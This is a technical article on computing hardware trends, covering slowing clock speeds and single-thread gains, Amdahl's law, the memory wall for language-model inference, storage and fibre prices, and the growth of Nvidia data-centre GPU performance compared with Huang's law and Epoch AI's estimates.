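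The industry took several more years to correct its forecast. In 2007 the roadmap cut the expected growth in clock speeds from about 17% a year to 8%, starting from 4.7 GHz, partly because of the limit on power. Even at that rate, clock speeds would have reached 9.4 GHz in 2016, more than twice the actual figure. From 2012 the roadmap assumed growth of 4.3% a year.

### Single-thread performance

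Single-thread performance, the speed at which a processor runs one sequence of instructions, depends on the processor's clock frequency and how much work it does in each cycle. Thompson gives the following growth rates. The doubling times and totals are calculated from them.

| Period | Yearly growth | Doubling time | Growth over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | 43-fold |
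| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years | 5.2-fold |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 6.1 years | 1.6-fold |
| 2015–2018 | 4% | 18 years | 1.1-fold |

Hennessy and Patterson's standard textbook, *Computer Architecture*, dates the 52% rate back to 1986 and puts the last rate at 3.5%. Performance rose about ninefold between 2003 and 2018, but would have risen more than 500-fold at 52% a year.

Growth in single-thread performance therefore slowed more gradually than growth in clock speeds, though the 23% rate for 2003 to 2011 is probably too high. The rates come from SPEC, a set of standard test programs. A compiler translates a program into the processor's own instructions, and from about 2007 many of the best SPEC scores came from using compilers that also spread the program over several cores automatically. Some of the measured gain came from these extra cores rather than from better single-thread performance.

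The 4% for 2015 to 2018 may understate the longer trend. Intel's next manufacturing process was years late, and it kept selling desktop processors based on its 2015 core design until early 2021. Growth has recovered somewhat since then. AMD claimed that its desktop cores did 19% more work per cycle in its 2020 generation, 13% more in 2022 and 16% more in 2024. Their maximum clock frequency also rose from 4.7 to 5.7 GHz between 2019 and 2024. Together these gains would give a 1.9-fold improvement, or about 14% a year, although AMD chose the tests behind its claims.

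Apple's laptop processors improved at a similar rate. On Geekbench 6, a widely used test, the single-core score rose from roughly 2,350 for the M1 of 2020 to roughly 4,200 for the M5 of 2025, or about 12% a year. More than half of that gain came from raising the clock from 3.2 to about 4.6 GHz. Apple could do this because its clock speeds had started well below its competitors', and it now has less room to raise them further.

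Single-thread performance seems to be growing at about its 2011 to 2015 pace again, doubling every five or six years. A return to 52% annual growth looks very unlikely without a new way to lower voltage.

### Where the remaining gains come from

The fastest desktop clock speed rose from 3.2 GHz in 2003 to 5 GHz in 2018, a factor of 1.6. The remaining gain in measured performance, nearly sixfold, must have come from other sources.

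Since clock speeds levelled off, most of the improvement in single-program speed has probably come from doing more work in each cycle. A modern core fetches several instructions at once and first runs those that aren't waiting for earlier results. When it reaches a branch, where the program could continue in either of two ways, it predicts which way and continues, then discards the work if the prediction was wrong. Larger caches also help because they hold recently used data in the processor's SRAM, so the core spends less time waiting for main memory.

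These methods use transistors inefficiently. Pollack's rule is a rough rule that a core's performance grows with the square root of its transistor count, so doubling the transistors makes it only about 40% faster. Kahng gave a similar figure of 50% more performance for a new design with two to three times the area of the old one. Programs also limit how much a wider core helps, because many instructions have to wait for the result of the one before.

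Single programs also benefit from short bursts of higher frequency, which manufacturers call "turbo". The limit on power applies to the whole chip, so when most cores are idle, one core can run at a higher voltage and frequency until the chip gets too hot. Rupp extended a well-known chart of processor trends to about 2015, found that single-thread performance was still rising slightly, and credited turbo and better power management.

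Better compilers can raise benchmark scores on old hardware. New compilers raised the score of the same Intel design 18-fold on Libquantum, a SPEC program that simulates a quantum computer. Libquantum spends most of its time in one simple loop, which makes it unusually easy to speed up, and few ordinary programs would gain nearly as much.

### Many cores and Amdahl's law

Manufacturers used most of their additional transistors to add cores, because this can increase performance with less additional power than raising the clock speed. Within a processor's normal range, a higher frequency needs a roughly proportional increase in voltage, so by the formula for switching power, power grows with about the cube of frequency. Raising the clock speed by a quarter nearly doubles the power. Two cores at 80% of full speed use about as much power as one at full speed, and together they can do 1.6 times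 as much work if the work can be divided between them.

By Rupp's count, Intel's server processors had up to 18 cores in the mid-2010s. He expected core counts to grow in proportion to transistor counts, and frequency and power to stay about the same. AMD's 192-core processor of 2024 has almost 11 times as many cores, so the count doubled about every three years. Rupp was right about frequency, but power rose from 145 watts for Intel's 18-core processor to as much as 500 watts for AMD's.

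Programs don't speed up in proportion to the number of cores. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the part of a program that has to run in sequence soon takes up most of the time. If a share *p* of the original running time can be divided perfectly among *n* cores, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

Suppose a program takes 100 minutes on one core, and 95 minutes of that work can be divided among several cores. On 64 cores, the divided work takes about one and a half minutes and the rest still takes five, so the program finishes in about 6.5 minutes, roughly 15 times as fast. Even with unlimited cores it would still take five minutes, so it can never run more than 20 times as fast.

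| Share that can be divided | 8 cores | 64 cores | 192 cores | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 95% | 5.9 | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| 99% | 7.5 | 39 | 66 | 100 |

If only half of a program's work can be split across cores, moving from 8 cores to 192 makes it about 12% faster under Amdahl's law. Real programs often speed up less than this, because cores have to exchange data and wait for each other.

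Amdahl's law assumes a task of fixed size, but users with more cores often take on larger tasks. A weather service can divide the atmosphere into smaller cells, and a website can serve more visitors, whose requests run separately. The part of the work that can be divided among cores then grows while the sequential part hardly changes, so many cores remain useful. The law is a stricter limit for someone who wants an existing program to finish the same task sooner.

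### How the dark silicon projections fared

Extra cores also need power. Suppose engineers double the number of transistors on a chip while voltage and frequency stay fixed. Each transistor has about 30% less capacitance, so the chip needs 1.4 times as much power. If the cooling can't handle the increase, only about 70% of the transistors can run at full speed after one generation, and about half after two. Engineers call the part that has to stay off "dark silicon".

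In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (2011), Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues estimated the size of this effect for a processor of fixed area and power, allowing for some further reduction in voltage. They projected that 21% of the chip would have to stay off at 22 nm, and more than half at 8 nm. They also projected that typical parallel programs would run only 7.9 times as fast by 2024, compared with 32 times if performance doubled every generation.

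Server processors have gained more than that, partly because manufacturers let chip area and power grow instead of holding them constant, as the projection assumed. An Intel server processor of 2010 had eight cores at 2.26 GHz and used up to 130 watts. AMD's 192-core processor has 24 times as many cores at almost the same base frequency, but it needs 3.8 times as much power and far more silicon. The number of cores per watt therefore rose about sixfold. If each core also does about twice as much work per cycle, which is a rough guess, throughput per watt rose about 12-fold. That figure applies to work that divides perfectly among cores, so the projected 7.9-fold gain for typical programs seems only moderately pessimistic.

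The prediction that half the chip would be off is harder to check, because designers found ways to use the area without running all of it at full speed. They filled much of it with cache, in which only a few cells switch at any moment. They also added circuits for single tasks, such as encryption or decoding video, which use less energy than a general-purpose core doing the same work and stay off when not needed. Designers also run the cores more slowly when all of them are busy. One core in AMD's processor can reach 3.7 GHz, but the company guarantees only 2.25 GHz when all 192 are working.

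## Have memory, storage and networks kept pace with processors?

Processors have improved faster than the parts that supply them with data. In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) estimated that every two years, the peak arithmetic rate of server hardware tripled, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between processors grew 1.4-fold. Over the full 20 years they studied, arithmetic rose 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and link bandwidth 30-fold. The arithmetic figure probably includes the switch to shorter number formats, since they credit 16-bit numbers with more than a tenfold gain, but the gap would be very wide even without that gain.

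When two quantities grow exponentially at different rates, the ratio between them also grows exponentially. William Wulf and Sally McKee made this point about processor and memory speeds in 1995 and called the resulting problem the "memory wall". Suppose a processor finds 80% of its data in cache and has to fetch the other 20% from DRAM, the computer's main memory. One operation in five then depends on DRAM. If a fetch takes more than five clock cycles, DRAM alone determines the speed, so a faster processor makes no difference.

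### DRAM capacity and price

A DRAM cell uses one transistor and a capacitor, which stores a bit as electric charge. This makes it much smaller and cheaper than a six-transistor SRAM cell, but the charge leaks away, so the chip has to keep rewriting every cell. Shrinking the cell is difficult because the capacitor has to hold enough charge for the chip to detect. Engineers have made capacitors taller and narrower to fit them into less area, but this gets harder with each generation.

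Patel, Shahroodi, Manglik and colleagues collected 58 DRAM datasheets published between 1970 and 2021 for *Rethinking the Producer-Consumer Relationship in Modern DRAM-Based Systems* (2024). The doubling times below come from the largest chips in their list.

| Period | Largest chip | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–1999 | 1 kilobit to 256 megabits | 1.6 years |
| 1999–2010 | 256 megabits to 4 gigabits | 2.8 years |
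| 2010–2018 | 4 to 16 gigabits | 4 years |

The list is a sample, so some dates may be a year or two late, but that can't explain such a large change. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes a similar slowdown. Capacity per die (a single piece of silicon) used to quadruple every three to six years. Quadrupling from the 8-gigabit dies of 2014 will take more than ten years, so capacity now takes over five years to double.

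DRAM capacity per dollar grew almost exactly exponentially for many years before the slowdown that Muehlhauser and Rieber reported in 2014. According to Ma and Patterson's figures, the price per gigabyte of ordinary DRAM fell by 46% between 2022 and 2025, or about 19% a year. In John McCallum's price list, which they reprint, memory for small computers fell from about $6.5 million per gigabyte in January 1980 to $176,000 in January 1987, or 40% a year.

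The 2014 slowdown therefore seems to have lasted, and *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a forum post, also found DRAM improving at the slower pace. But three years is a short period in a market that swings between glut and shortage, and prices surged in 2026. DRAM has been through slow decades before. Tuomi's figure for 1986 to 1996 was also 19% a year.

In Muehlhauser and Rieber's chart, SRAM prices fell steeply in the 1980s and more slowly after 1990. Most SRAM is now part of the processor, so its cost depends on how much silicon each cell takes up. TSMC's smallest SRAM cell didn't shrink between its 5 nm process and its main 3 nm process. If, as is likely, silicon made with the newer process costs more per square millimetre, a dollar bought less SRAM after the change.

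### Why the delay hardly falls

To read from DRAM, the processor first signals the chip to open a row of cells. Each cell in the row releases its charge onto a long shared wire, called a bitline, and an amplifier at the end detects the small change in voltage. The chip then sends the requested bits, restores the charge in the cells and prepares the bitlines for the next row. The row cycle time is the shortest time between opening two different rows.

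Patel and colleagues report that the median row cycle time fell by 2.89% a year between 1970 and 2000 and by 1.53% a year between 2000 and 2015. They appear to have divided the total fall by the number of years, because only this method reproduces their figure of 2.00% a year for the whole period. That would mean total falls of about 87% and 23%, or compound rates of 6.5% and 1.7% a year. Row cycles became about 7.5 times as fast in the first 30 years and 1.3 times as fast in the next 15.

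In a popular comparison, *Breaking the Memory Wall for AI Chip with a New Dimension* (2020) puts growth since the 1980s at 60% a year for computing power and 7% for DRAM performance. The DRAM figure fits latency before 2000, when delays fell by 6.5% a year, which is a 7% yearly gain in speed. For later years it is much too high for latency and too low for bandwidth.

Over the 18 years to 2017, the capacity of DRAM chips grew 128-fold and their bandwidth 20-fold, while their basic delays barely changed, according to Chang's *Understanding and Improving the Latency of DRAM-Based Memory Systems* (2017). Bandwidth can grow without shortening these delays because an open row already holds thousands of bits. Engineers can transfer those bits faster by using more wires or faster ones, but the processor still has to wait for the row to open.

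Manufacturers could have reduced this wait. Smaller cells would normally make DRAM both cheaper and faster, but manufacturers used longer bitlines, which save area by letting more cells share each amplifier. A longer bitline also has more resistance and capacitance, so its voltage changes more slowly (*Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation*, 2023). Over one 11-year period, the cost per bit fell 16-fold but the row cycle time fell only 26% (Lee, *Reducing DRAM Latency at Low Cost by Exploiting Heterogeneity*, 2016). Lee calls this a deliberate trade-off, since faster DRAM exists but costs more per bit. Part of the delay is also a safety margin, because manufacturers set the specified delay to suit the slowest cells. Chang found that many cells work with delays well below the specified one.

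A delay of 60 nanoseconds lasts about one clock cycle at 16 MHz, the speed of Intel's first 80386 processors, but 300 cycles at 5 GHz, which is why computers need large caches.

### High-bandwidth memory

AI chips get their bandwidth from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of up to 16 DRAM dies beside the processor. The short distance allows far more wires. An ordinary memory module has 64 data wires and delivers about 51 gigabytes a second (GB/s). An HBM4 stack, the 2026 version, has 2,048 data wires and, at the same speed per wire, delivers 1,638 GB/s, 32 times as much.

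Ma and Patterson list the maximum bandwidth of a stack as 128 GB/s in 2013 and 2,048 GB/s in 2026, growth of about 24% a year. Maximum capacity also rose 16-fold, from 4 to 64 gigabytes. Denser dies account for a factor of four, and stacking 16 dies instead of four accounts for another factor of four. As with the largest processors, much of the growth comes from putting more silicon in each package.

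Taller stacks are harder to make. Ma and Patterson report that HBM's price per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth rose 35% from 2023 to 2025, while both prices fell for ordinary DRAM. They cite a bank report from 2024, so the 2025 prices were presumably forecasts. They expect HBM and ordinary DRAM prices to keep diverging in the long run.

### Disks, tape and flash

A hard disk stores each bit in a small patch of magnetic grains. Smaller patches need smaller grains, and if these get too small, ordinary heat can flip their magnetisation. A more stable material would hold the bit, but the write head's magnetic field is too weak to change it. Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) briefly heats the spot with a laser during writing so that the head can change the bit.

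Disk prices per gigabyte had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several drive factories in October 2011. Prices rose, then stayed fairly flat until 2014, when Muehlhauser and Rieber wrote that the floods had slowed the trend, "at least for now". Some computing companies had planned their prices expecting disks to keep getting cheaper, and struggled to offer the services they had promised.

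Later prices show no sign of a return to the old trend, as should have happened once the factories reopened if the floods had been the only cause. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives $46 per terabyte for 2010 and $14.40 for 2022, a fall of only 9% a year, with a halving time of more than seven years. For 2025 it uses $20 from a different source, which may cover different kinds of drive.

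The reason is that drive capacity grew more slowly after 2010. The capacity of large 3.5-inch drives grew 52% a year from 1991 to 2010, from 1 gigabyte to 3 terabytes. It then grew 22% a year to reach 10 terabytes in 2016, and 13% a year to reach 30 terabytes in 2025. If the price per terabyte had fallen in line with the 1991–2010 growth in capacity, it would have been about 30 cents in 2022. Density grew even more slowly than capacity after 2016, because manufacturers also added capacity by fitting more disks into each drive, which they filled with helium because it causes less drag than air.

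According to the news summary *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* (2026), the magazine's article *How far can we push computing?* says that growth in magnetic storage density has become very slow and that fibre capacity is levelling off. The summary gives no growth rates for either. The claim about disks fits the late 2010s well but may already be too pessimistic. Zheng and colleagues put density growth with HAMR at around 20% a year, although they cautiously assume that prices will fall by only 10% a year.

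The fall in the price of tape, which companies use for archives, has slowed more. The price per terabyte fell 24% a year from 2013 to 2017 (from $46.90 to $15.70), 8% a year from 2017 to 2021 (to $11.30) and 2% a year from 2021 to 2025 (to $10.40). Zheng and colleagues attribute a decline of about 12% a year to the early generations, but 12% is the average for all twelve years.

Growth has slowed less in flash memory, which is used in phones and solid-state drives. Samsung's chips went from 256 megabits in 1999 to 64 gigabits in 2007, doubling every year. Ma and Patterson now put the doubling time at three years. When cells in a single layer became too small to hold their charge reliably, manufacturers began stacking layers, and the newest chips have more than 300. Manufacturers can keep adding layers for some time, but each one requires more manufacturing steps, so cost per bit falls more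 slowly than capacity grows.

### Optical fibre and links between chips

Optical fibre carries data as pulses of light. In the 1990s engineers learned to send many colours through one fibre, each with its own stream of data, and in 1996 laboratories reached one terabit a second. The record for an ordinary single-core fibre was about 100 terabits a second in 2011 and 402 in 2024. Growth was about 36% a year from 1996 to 2011 and 11% a year from then to 2024, which supports MIT Technology Review's description. These are laboratory records, and commercial cables carry much less.

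A stronger signal carries more data through an optical fibre despite background noise, but beyond a certain power the light distorts itself in the glass. Further growth has to come from more colours of light or more paths. Puri (2026), in *Scaling AI infrastructure with multi-core and hollow-core fiber*, recommends fibres with several cores and hollow fibres that guide light through air. He runs STL, a fibre manufacturer, so he has a commercial interest in both.

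Hollow fibres also reduce latency. Light travels through glass at about two thirds of its speed in air, so a signal needs at least 28 milliseconds to cross the 5,600 kilometres between New York and London. A hollow fibre could cut that by about a third, and no later invention could cut it much further on the same route.

Optical links inside data centres have improved faster than long-distance fibre. Over two decades, bandwidth density rose 150-fold and energy per bit fell 40-fold, according to figures from Anna Tatarczak of Coherent, a component maker, reported in IO+'s *AI is photonics’ killer app. Can chipmakers keep up?* (2026). Bandwidth density therefore grew about 28% a year, faster than the 18% a year Gholami and colleagues found for links between processors, but it measures how much data fits through a given space, not the speed of a whole link.

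### Operations per byte on three GPUs

A chip's peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations the chip can perform in the time it takes to read one byte. A program that performs fewer operations per byte it reads has to wait for memory. The table uses Nvidia's specifications for 16-bit numbers. A TFLOP/s is a trillion operations a second, and a TB/s is a trillion bytes a second.

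| GPU | Year of generation | Arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 2020 | 312 TFLOP/s | 2.04 TB/s | 153 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 TFLOP/s | 3.35 TB/s | 295 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 TFLOP/s | 8.0 TB/s | 281 |

The ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth nearly doubled from the A100 to the H100, then fell slightly with the B200. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) cites the total growth from the A100 to the B200, about sevenfold in arithmetic and fourfold in bandwidth, as evidence of the memory wall. Those figures are correct, but the gap widened only between the A100 and the H100.

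The choice of model within a generation matters almost as much. The original A100, with 40 gigabytes of slower memory, has a ratio of 201, and the rise to the B200 looks much smaller when measured from there. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 4.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, so its ratio is only 206.

Ma and Patterson report a much wider gap. Between 2012 and 2022 the 64-bit arithmetic rate of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold and their bandwidth 17-fold, so the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth grew 4.7-fold. The 2022 rate, 67 TFLOP/s for the H100, includes special matrix units that GPUs didn't have in 2012. Without them the H100 is rated at 34 TFLOP/s, so including them doubles the apparent growth in arithmetic. Ma and Patterson expect the gap to keep widening, but in 64-bit arithmetic it has already narrowed. The newer B200 is rated at only about 40 TFLOP/s, because Nvidia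 gave more of the chip to the short number formats that AI uses.

Comparing different number formats can also exaggerate the gap between processors and memory. If a chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, its operations per byte double. But each number takes up one byte instead of two, so memory also delivers twice as many numbers a second, and the operations available for each number stay the same. A chart that runs from 64-bit ratings to 4-bit ratings therefore shows the gap widening far more than it does for programs.

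### Why memory limits text generation

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and must finish each token before starting the next. It uses its weights, the numbers it learned during training, to produce every token. The GPU's fast on-chip memory is too small to hold all the weights, so the GPU has to read them from HBM again for each token.

A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on one B200. Generating each token requires reading all the weights, which takes 17.5 milliseconds at 8 TB/s, so one user can get at most 57 tokens a second. The calculation needs about two operations per weight, which takes the chip 0.06 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling their speed would make almost no difference.

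Companies avoid much of this waste by serving many users at once, so that each weight the GPU reads helps produce a token for every user. With 16-bit weights, a B200 performs about one operation per byte read for each user, so it needs roughly 280 users to keep its arithmetic units busy. But each conversation also has a KV cache, which stores data about the earlier text. The GPU has to read this cache for every new token, and users can't share it. Longer conversations have larger caches, which take more of the bandwidth to read.

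Gholami and colleagues demonstrated the effect with two older models of similar size. BERT-Base processes a whole passage at once, while GPT-2 generates one token at a time. Both needed about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 took much longer because it moved far more data. The test used an ordinary Intel processor and served one user at a time, which is the worst case for generation. It therefore shows why the problem occurs, but is less informative about how large it is in a modern data centre.

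Training and the first stage of answering a request, when the model reads the user's prompt, are less affected because they process many tokens in parallel. Ma and Patterson argue that recent models make the generation stage harder, because reasoning models write long chains of intermediate text before they answer. Many models also divide their weights among "experts" and use only a few for each token. That reduces the arithmetic, but the system still has to store every expert, and it can share fewer of the weights it reads among users whose tokens need different experts.

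A model too large for one GPU also has to send data between chips at every step. When there are few users, these messages are small, so the delay before each one arrives matters more than the link's bandwidth. Ma and Patterson therefore want networks with fewer hops between chips, even if that reduces bandwidth somewhat.

### Proposed remedies

Shorter number formats help immediately. Gholami and colleagues report that engineers can usually store a trained model's weights in 4 bits with little loss of accuracy, which cuts memory use and delay by up to a factor of eight. During training, software can discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. This cuts memory use by up to a factor of five but adds about 20% more arithmetic, which is worthwhile when memory is the tighter constraint.

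Some companies built AI chips around SRAM instead. Groq's processor reads its on-chip memory at about 80 TB/s, ten times the bandwidth of a B200. That memory holds only hundreds of megabytes, so a 140-gigabyte model would need hundreds of these chips. According to Ma and Patterson, Groq and Cerebras, which makes wafer-sized chips, later had to add external DRAM.

High-bandwidth flash would stack flash dies as HBM stacks DRAM. Ma and Patterson estimate that one stack could hold 512 gigabytes, about ten times as much as an HBM4 stack, and be read at the same rate. Flash takes microseconds to start a read and wears out with repeated writing, so it would suit weights, which don't change while a model is in use, but not the KV cache.

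Another approach is to stack the processor directly above or below the memory so that connections can cover the whole surface instead of just the edge. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) calls such stacking essential, and Ma and Patterson also recommend it. The main difficulty is heat, since a stack has less surface to cool. Ma and Patterson suggest running the arithmetic units at a lower clock speed and voltage, which would slow text generation only slightly because those units are idle most of the time.

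## Why have AI chips kept improving faster than other processors?

On Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, the peak rate of 16-bit arithmetic doubled about every 17 months between 2007 and 2025. Single-thread performance on ordinary processors now takes five or six years to double. GPUs kept improving because AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). Thousands of small arithmetic units can share almost all of that work, so Amdahl's law hardly limits GPUs, and extra transistors make them faster. Manufacturers also built circuits just for matrix multiplication and used fewer bits for each number, but they can repeat these gains only a few times. Since Nvidia introduced its matrix circuits in 2017, the 16-bit rate of its best chip has doubled only about every two years.

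### Trends across 102 GPUs

For *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia released from 2007 to 2025. They left out gaming cards and packages that combine a GPU with a CPU. They used Nvidia's theoretical peak rates because no benchmark covers every GPU over that period. For each measure, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the values against the release year and calculated the doubling time from its slope.

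| Measure | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 62% | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 51% | 1.67 years |
| 64-bit arithmetic, GPUs with many 64-bit units | 40% | 2.05 years |
| 64-bit arithmetic, GPUs with few 64-bit units | 20% | 3.79 years |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.3 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.03 years |
| Rated power | 5% | 15 years |

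Del Sozzo and colleagues show their 90% confidence intervals only on a chart, but we can estimate them from the number of GPUs and the share of the variation that each line explains. The interval is about 1.4 to 1.5 years for 16-bit arithmetic, 1.6 to 1.8 for 32-bit, 3.1 to 3.6 for memory size and 3.1 to 3.8 for bandwidth. It is much wider for price (4.2 to 6.2 years) and power (11 to 25 years). All the intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes that every GPU is independent evidence, and at least eleven of the 102 are versions of two cards, the K20 and K40.

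The power trend is slow partly because a standard expansion card can draw only about 300 watts, and 60 of the GPUs are rated between 200 and 300. Power rose faster among the best GPUs of each year, from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025. Across these 18 GPUs, 16-bit speed doubled every 1.3 years, only slightly more slowly than the performance of Intel's desktop processors did in the late 1990s.

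### Circuits for matrix multiplication

An ordinary core reads two numbers for each multiplication. Nvidia's Tensor Core, a matrix unit introduced in 2017, reads two four-by-four blocks of numbers and multiplies them in one step. That takes 64 multiplications but only 32 input numbers, because the unit uses each number four times. An ordinary core would have to read 128 numbers and process many more instructions to do the same calculation. Since this extra reading and processing can take more energy than the arithmetic itself, a matrix unit does much more arithmetic with the same power.

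Nvidia's P100 of 2016 had no matrix units and reached 21 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. The V100 of 2017 added matrix units and reached 125 TFLOP/s, about six times as much, with only about 40% more transistors. From the V100 to the B300 of 2025, the rate rose 18-fold, doubling every 1.9 years on average.

AMD's record also suggests that adding matrix units gives a single large jump in speed. In 2017 its best data-centre GPU had a fifth of the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's V100. AMD added matrix units in 2020, and by 2025 its best GPU was 12% faster than Nvidia's, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

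Without matrix units, GPUs would have stayed close to the pace of Moore's law. The 2007 C870 performed 0.35 TFLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, and the general-purpose cores of the 2024 B200 perform about 75 TFLOP/s, a doubling every 2.2 years. The table shows a shorter doubling time of 1.67 years because it includes matrix units from 2020 on. The matrix units' "32-bit" format takes up 32 bits in memory, but the units use only 19 of them and calculate with about the precision of a 16-bit number. The B200 reaches 1,125 TFLOP/s in this format.

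### From the P100 to the B200

The B200 came out eight years after the P100 and is about 106 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic, performing 2,250 TFLOP/s compared with 21.2. The table divides this gain into factors that multiply to give the total. The density and area figures come from the earlier comparison of the two designs, and the clock speeds are about 1.5 GHz for the P100 and 1.9 GHz for the B200.

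| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| More transistors per square millimetre | about 5 |
| Larger dies | about 1.4 |
| Two dies instead of one | 2 |
| Higher clock frequency | about 1.25 |
| More operations per transistor in each cycle | about 6 |
| Total | about 106 |

Matrix units probably account for most of the sixfold gain in operations per transistor, but specifications don't show how much of each chip Nvidia devotes to them. Number formats contribute nothing here, because both ratings are for 16-bit numbers. Extra silicon, from larger dies and a second die, accounts for a factor of about 2.8.

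Higher power made much of this possible. The P100 is rated at 300 watts and the B200 at about 1,000. According to Zheng and colleagues' figures, the B200 does 32 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per joule as the P100, and the rest of the 106-fold gain comes from using 3.3 times as much power. If a B200 were limited to 300 watts, the gain would probably be somewhat more than 32-fold, because chips are more efficient at lower clock speeds, but it would still be well below 106-fold.

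GPUs have also had larger power and cost budgets than CPUs. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's B300 uses 2.2 to 3.1 times as much power as the leading Intel and AMD CPUs of 2025 and costs almost five times as much.

The repetitive design of a GPU makes large dies more affordable, because Nvidia can include spare cores and still sell many chips that have a few faulty ones. The full design of its H100 generation has 18,432 cores for 32-bit arithmetic, but the GPUs it sells have at most 16,896 of them switched on.

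### Gains that will run out

Nvidia's dies are already as large as lithography machines allow, so adding silicon requires more dies per package, which raises cost and power use. Transistor density can still rise, but only slowly.

Nvidia can also make room for more matrix units by removing other circuits. It has already removed most of its units for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations often need but AI doesn't. The B300 has so few left that AMD's best GPU of the same year is 63 times as fast at this arithmetic. Nvidia can therefore gain little more space this way.

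Shorter number formats have an even clearer limit. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed of a matrix unit, and manufacturers have gone from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. Engineers make 4 bits work by giving each small group of numbers a shared scale, so that the 16 values cover the range the group needs. Only two halvings remain, to 2 bits (four values) and then 1 bit (two values). Even if models worked well with one bit, these would increase speed by only a factor of four.

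The move from 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit and 8-bit matrix units was one of the main causes of past progress in AI hardware, according to an earlier study cited in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). The 16-bit trend of Del Sozzo and colleagues also includes a switch from 32 to 16 bits, because they used 32-bit rates for GPUs before 2016, which had no 16-bit circuits. The best GPU's rate doubled about 12.6 times between 2007 and 2025, and roughly one of these doublings came from the shorter format.

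Since 2020, Nvidia's GPUs have also been able to skip zeros, a feature called sparsity support. It doubles the peak rate if at least two of every four numbers are zero. Counting this higher rate shortens the 16-bit doubling time to 1.27 years, but not every program has zeros in this pattern. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends they found will continue at the same rates, because shorter formats and multiple dies may soon bring diminishing returns.

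### Huang's law

In a 2018 keynote, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced a "new law". According to The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on*, he said that Nvidia's GPUs had made molecular simulations 25 times as fast in five years, compared with a tenfold gain from Moore's law. A writer at the magazine IEEE Spectrum soon named the trend Huang's law.

The 2018 claim was about the speed of a real application, but in 2024 Huang presented a 1,000-fold gain in peak rates over eight years, from 19 TFLOP/s on the P100 to 20,000 on the B200. The P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers, while the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes that the chip can skip half of them, which is called sparsity. The gain works out to 138% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this is nearly double the fastest rate they found, 73% a year for 16-bit arithmetic with sparsity, and that number formats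 can't keep getting shorter.

Their objection is right, but number formats explain only part of the difference. Going from 16 to 4 bits accounts for a factor of four in Huang's comparison, and sparsity for another factor of two. The remaining gain, about 130-fold, is a doubling every 14 months, still faster than the 17-month average since 2007. Much of the rest of the difference comes from Huang's starting point, the P100, which was Nvidia's last leading data-centre GPU without matrix units.

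American export rules use Total Processing Performance (TPP), which makes different number formats easier to compare. TPP multiplies the peak rate, without sparsity, by the number of bits in the format, so a 4-bit operation counts a quarter as much as a 16-bit one. The gain in Huang's comparison also shrinks to about 130-fold by this measure.

Some of the gain from short formats is real for companies that run trained models, since 4-bit weights often work almost as well as 16-bit ones. Huang's law is a much worse guide to future growth, because even if 16-bit arithmetic improved as much again as it did between the P100 and the B200, another thousandfold gain in eight years would require an extra factor of eight from another source.

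### Why Epoch AI finds slower growth

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found much slower growth. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare its estimates with their own:

| Format | Del Sozzo and colleagues | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 62% a year | 36% a year |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 51% a year | 28% a year |

Epoch AI's data covers 170 desktop GPUs, specialised AI chips and other devices from several manufacturers. Each device counts equally in the trend, even if few AI developers use it. Epoch AI also fits separate trends for ordinary cores and matrix units, so the jump between them doesn't appear in either trend. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine the two, arguing that both kinds of circuit have to share the space on a chip.

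Among Nvidia's best GPUs, 16-bit speed rose about 6,400-fold between 2007 and 2025. Without the sixfold jump from the P100 to the V100, it would have grown by about 48% a year. By this rough calculation, the jump could explain around half of the difference between the two 16-bit estimates, and the choice of chips could explain most of the rest.

Weighting the chips differently can also change the estimated growth rate considerably. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 when it weighted chips by how much buyers spent on them. Its earlier estimate was 30% a year, although the two estimates cover different periods.

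Del Sozzo and colleagues' combined trend better describes how much faster the GPUs available to AI developers became. Epoch AI's separate trends are a safer basis for forecasts, because matrix units won't be introduced again.

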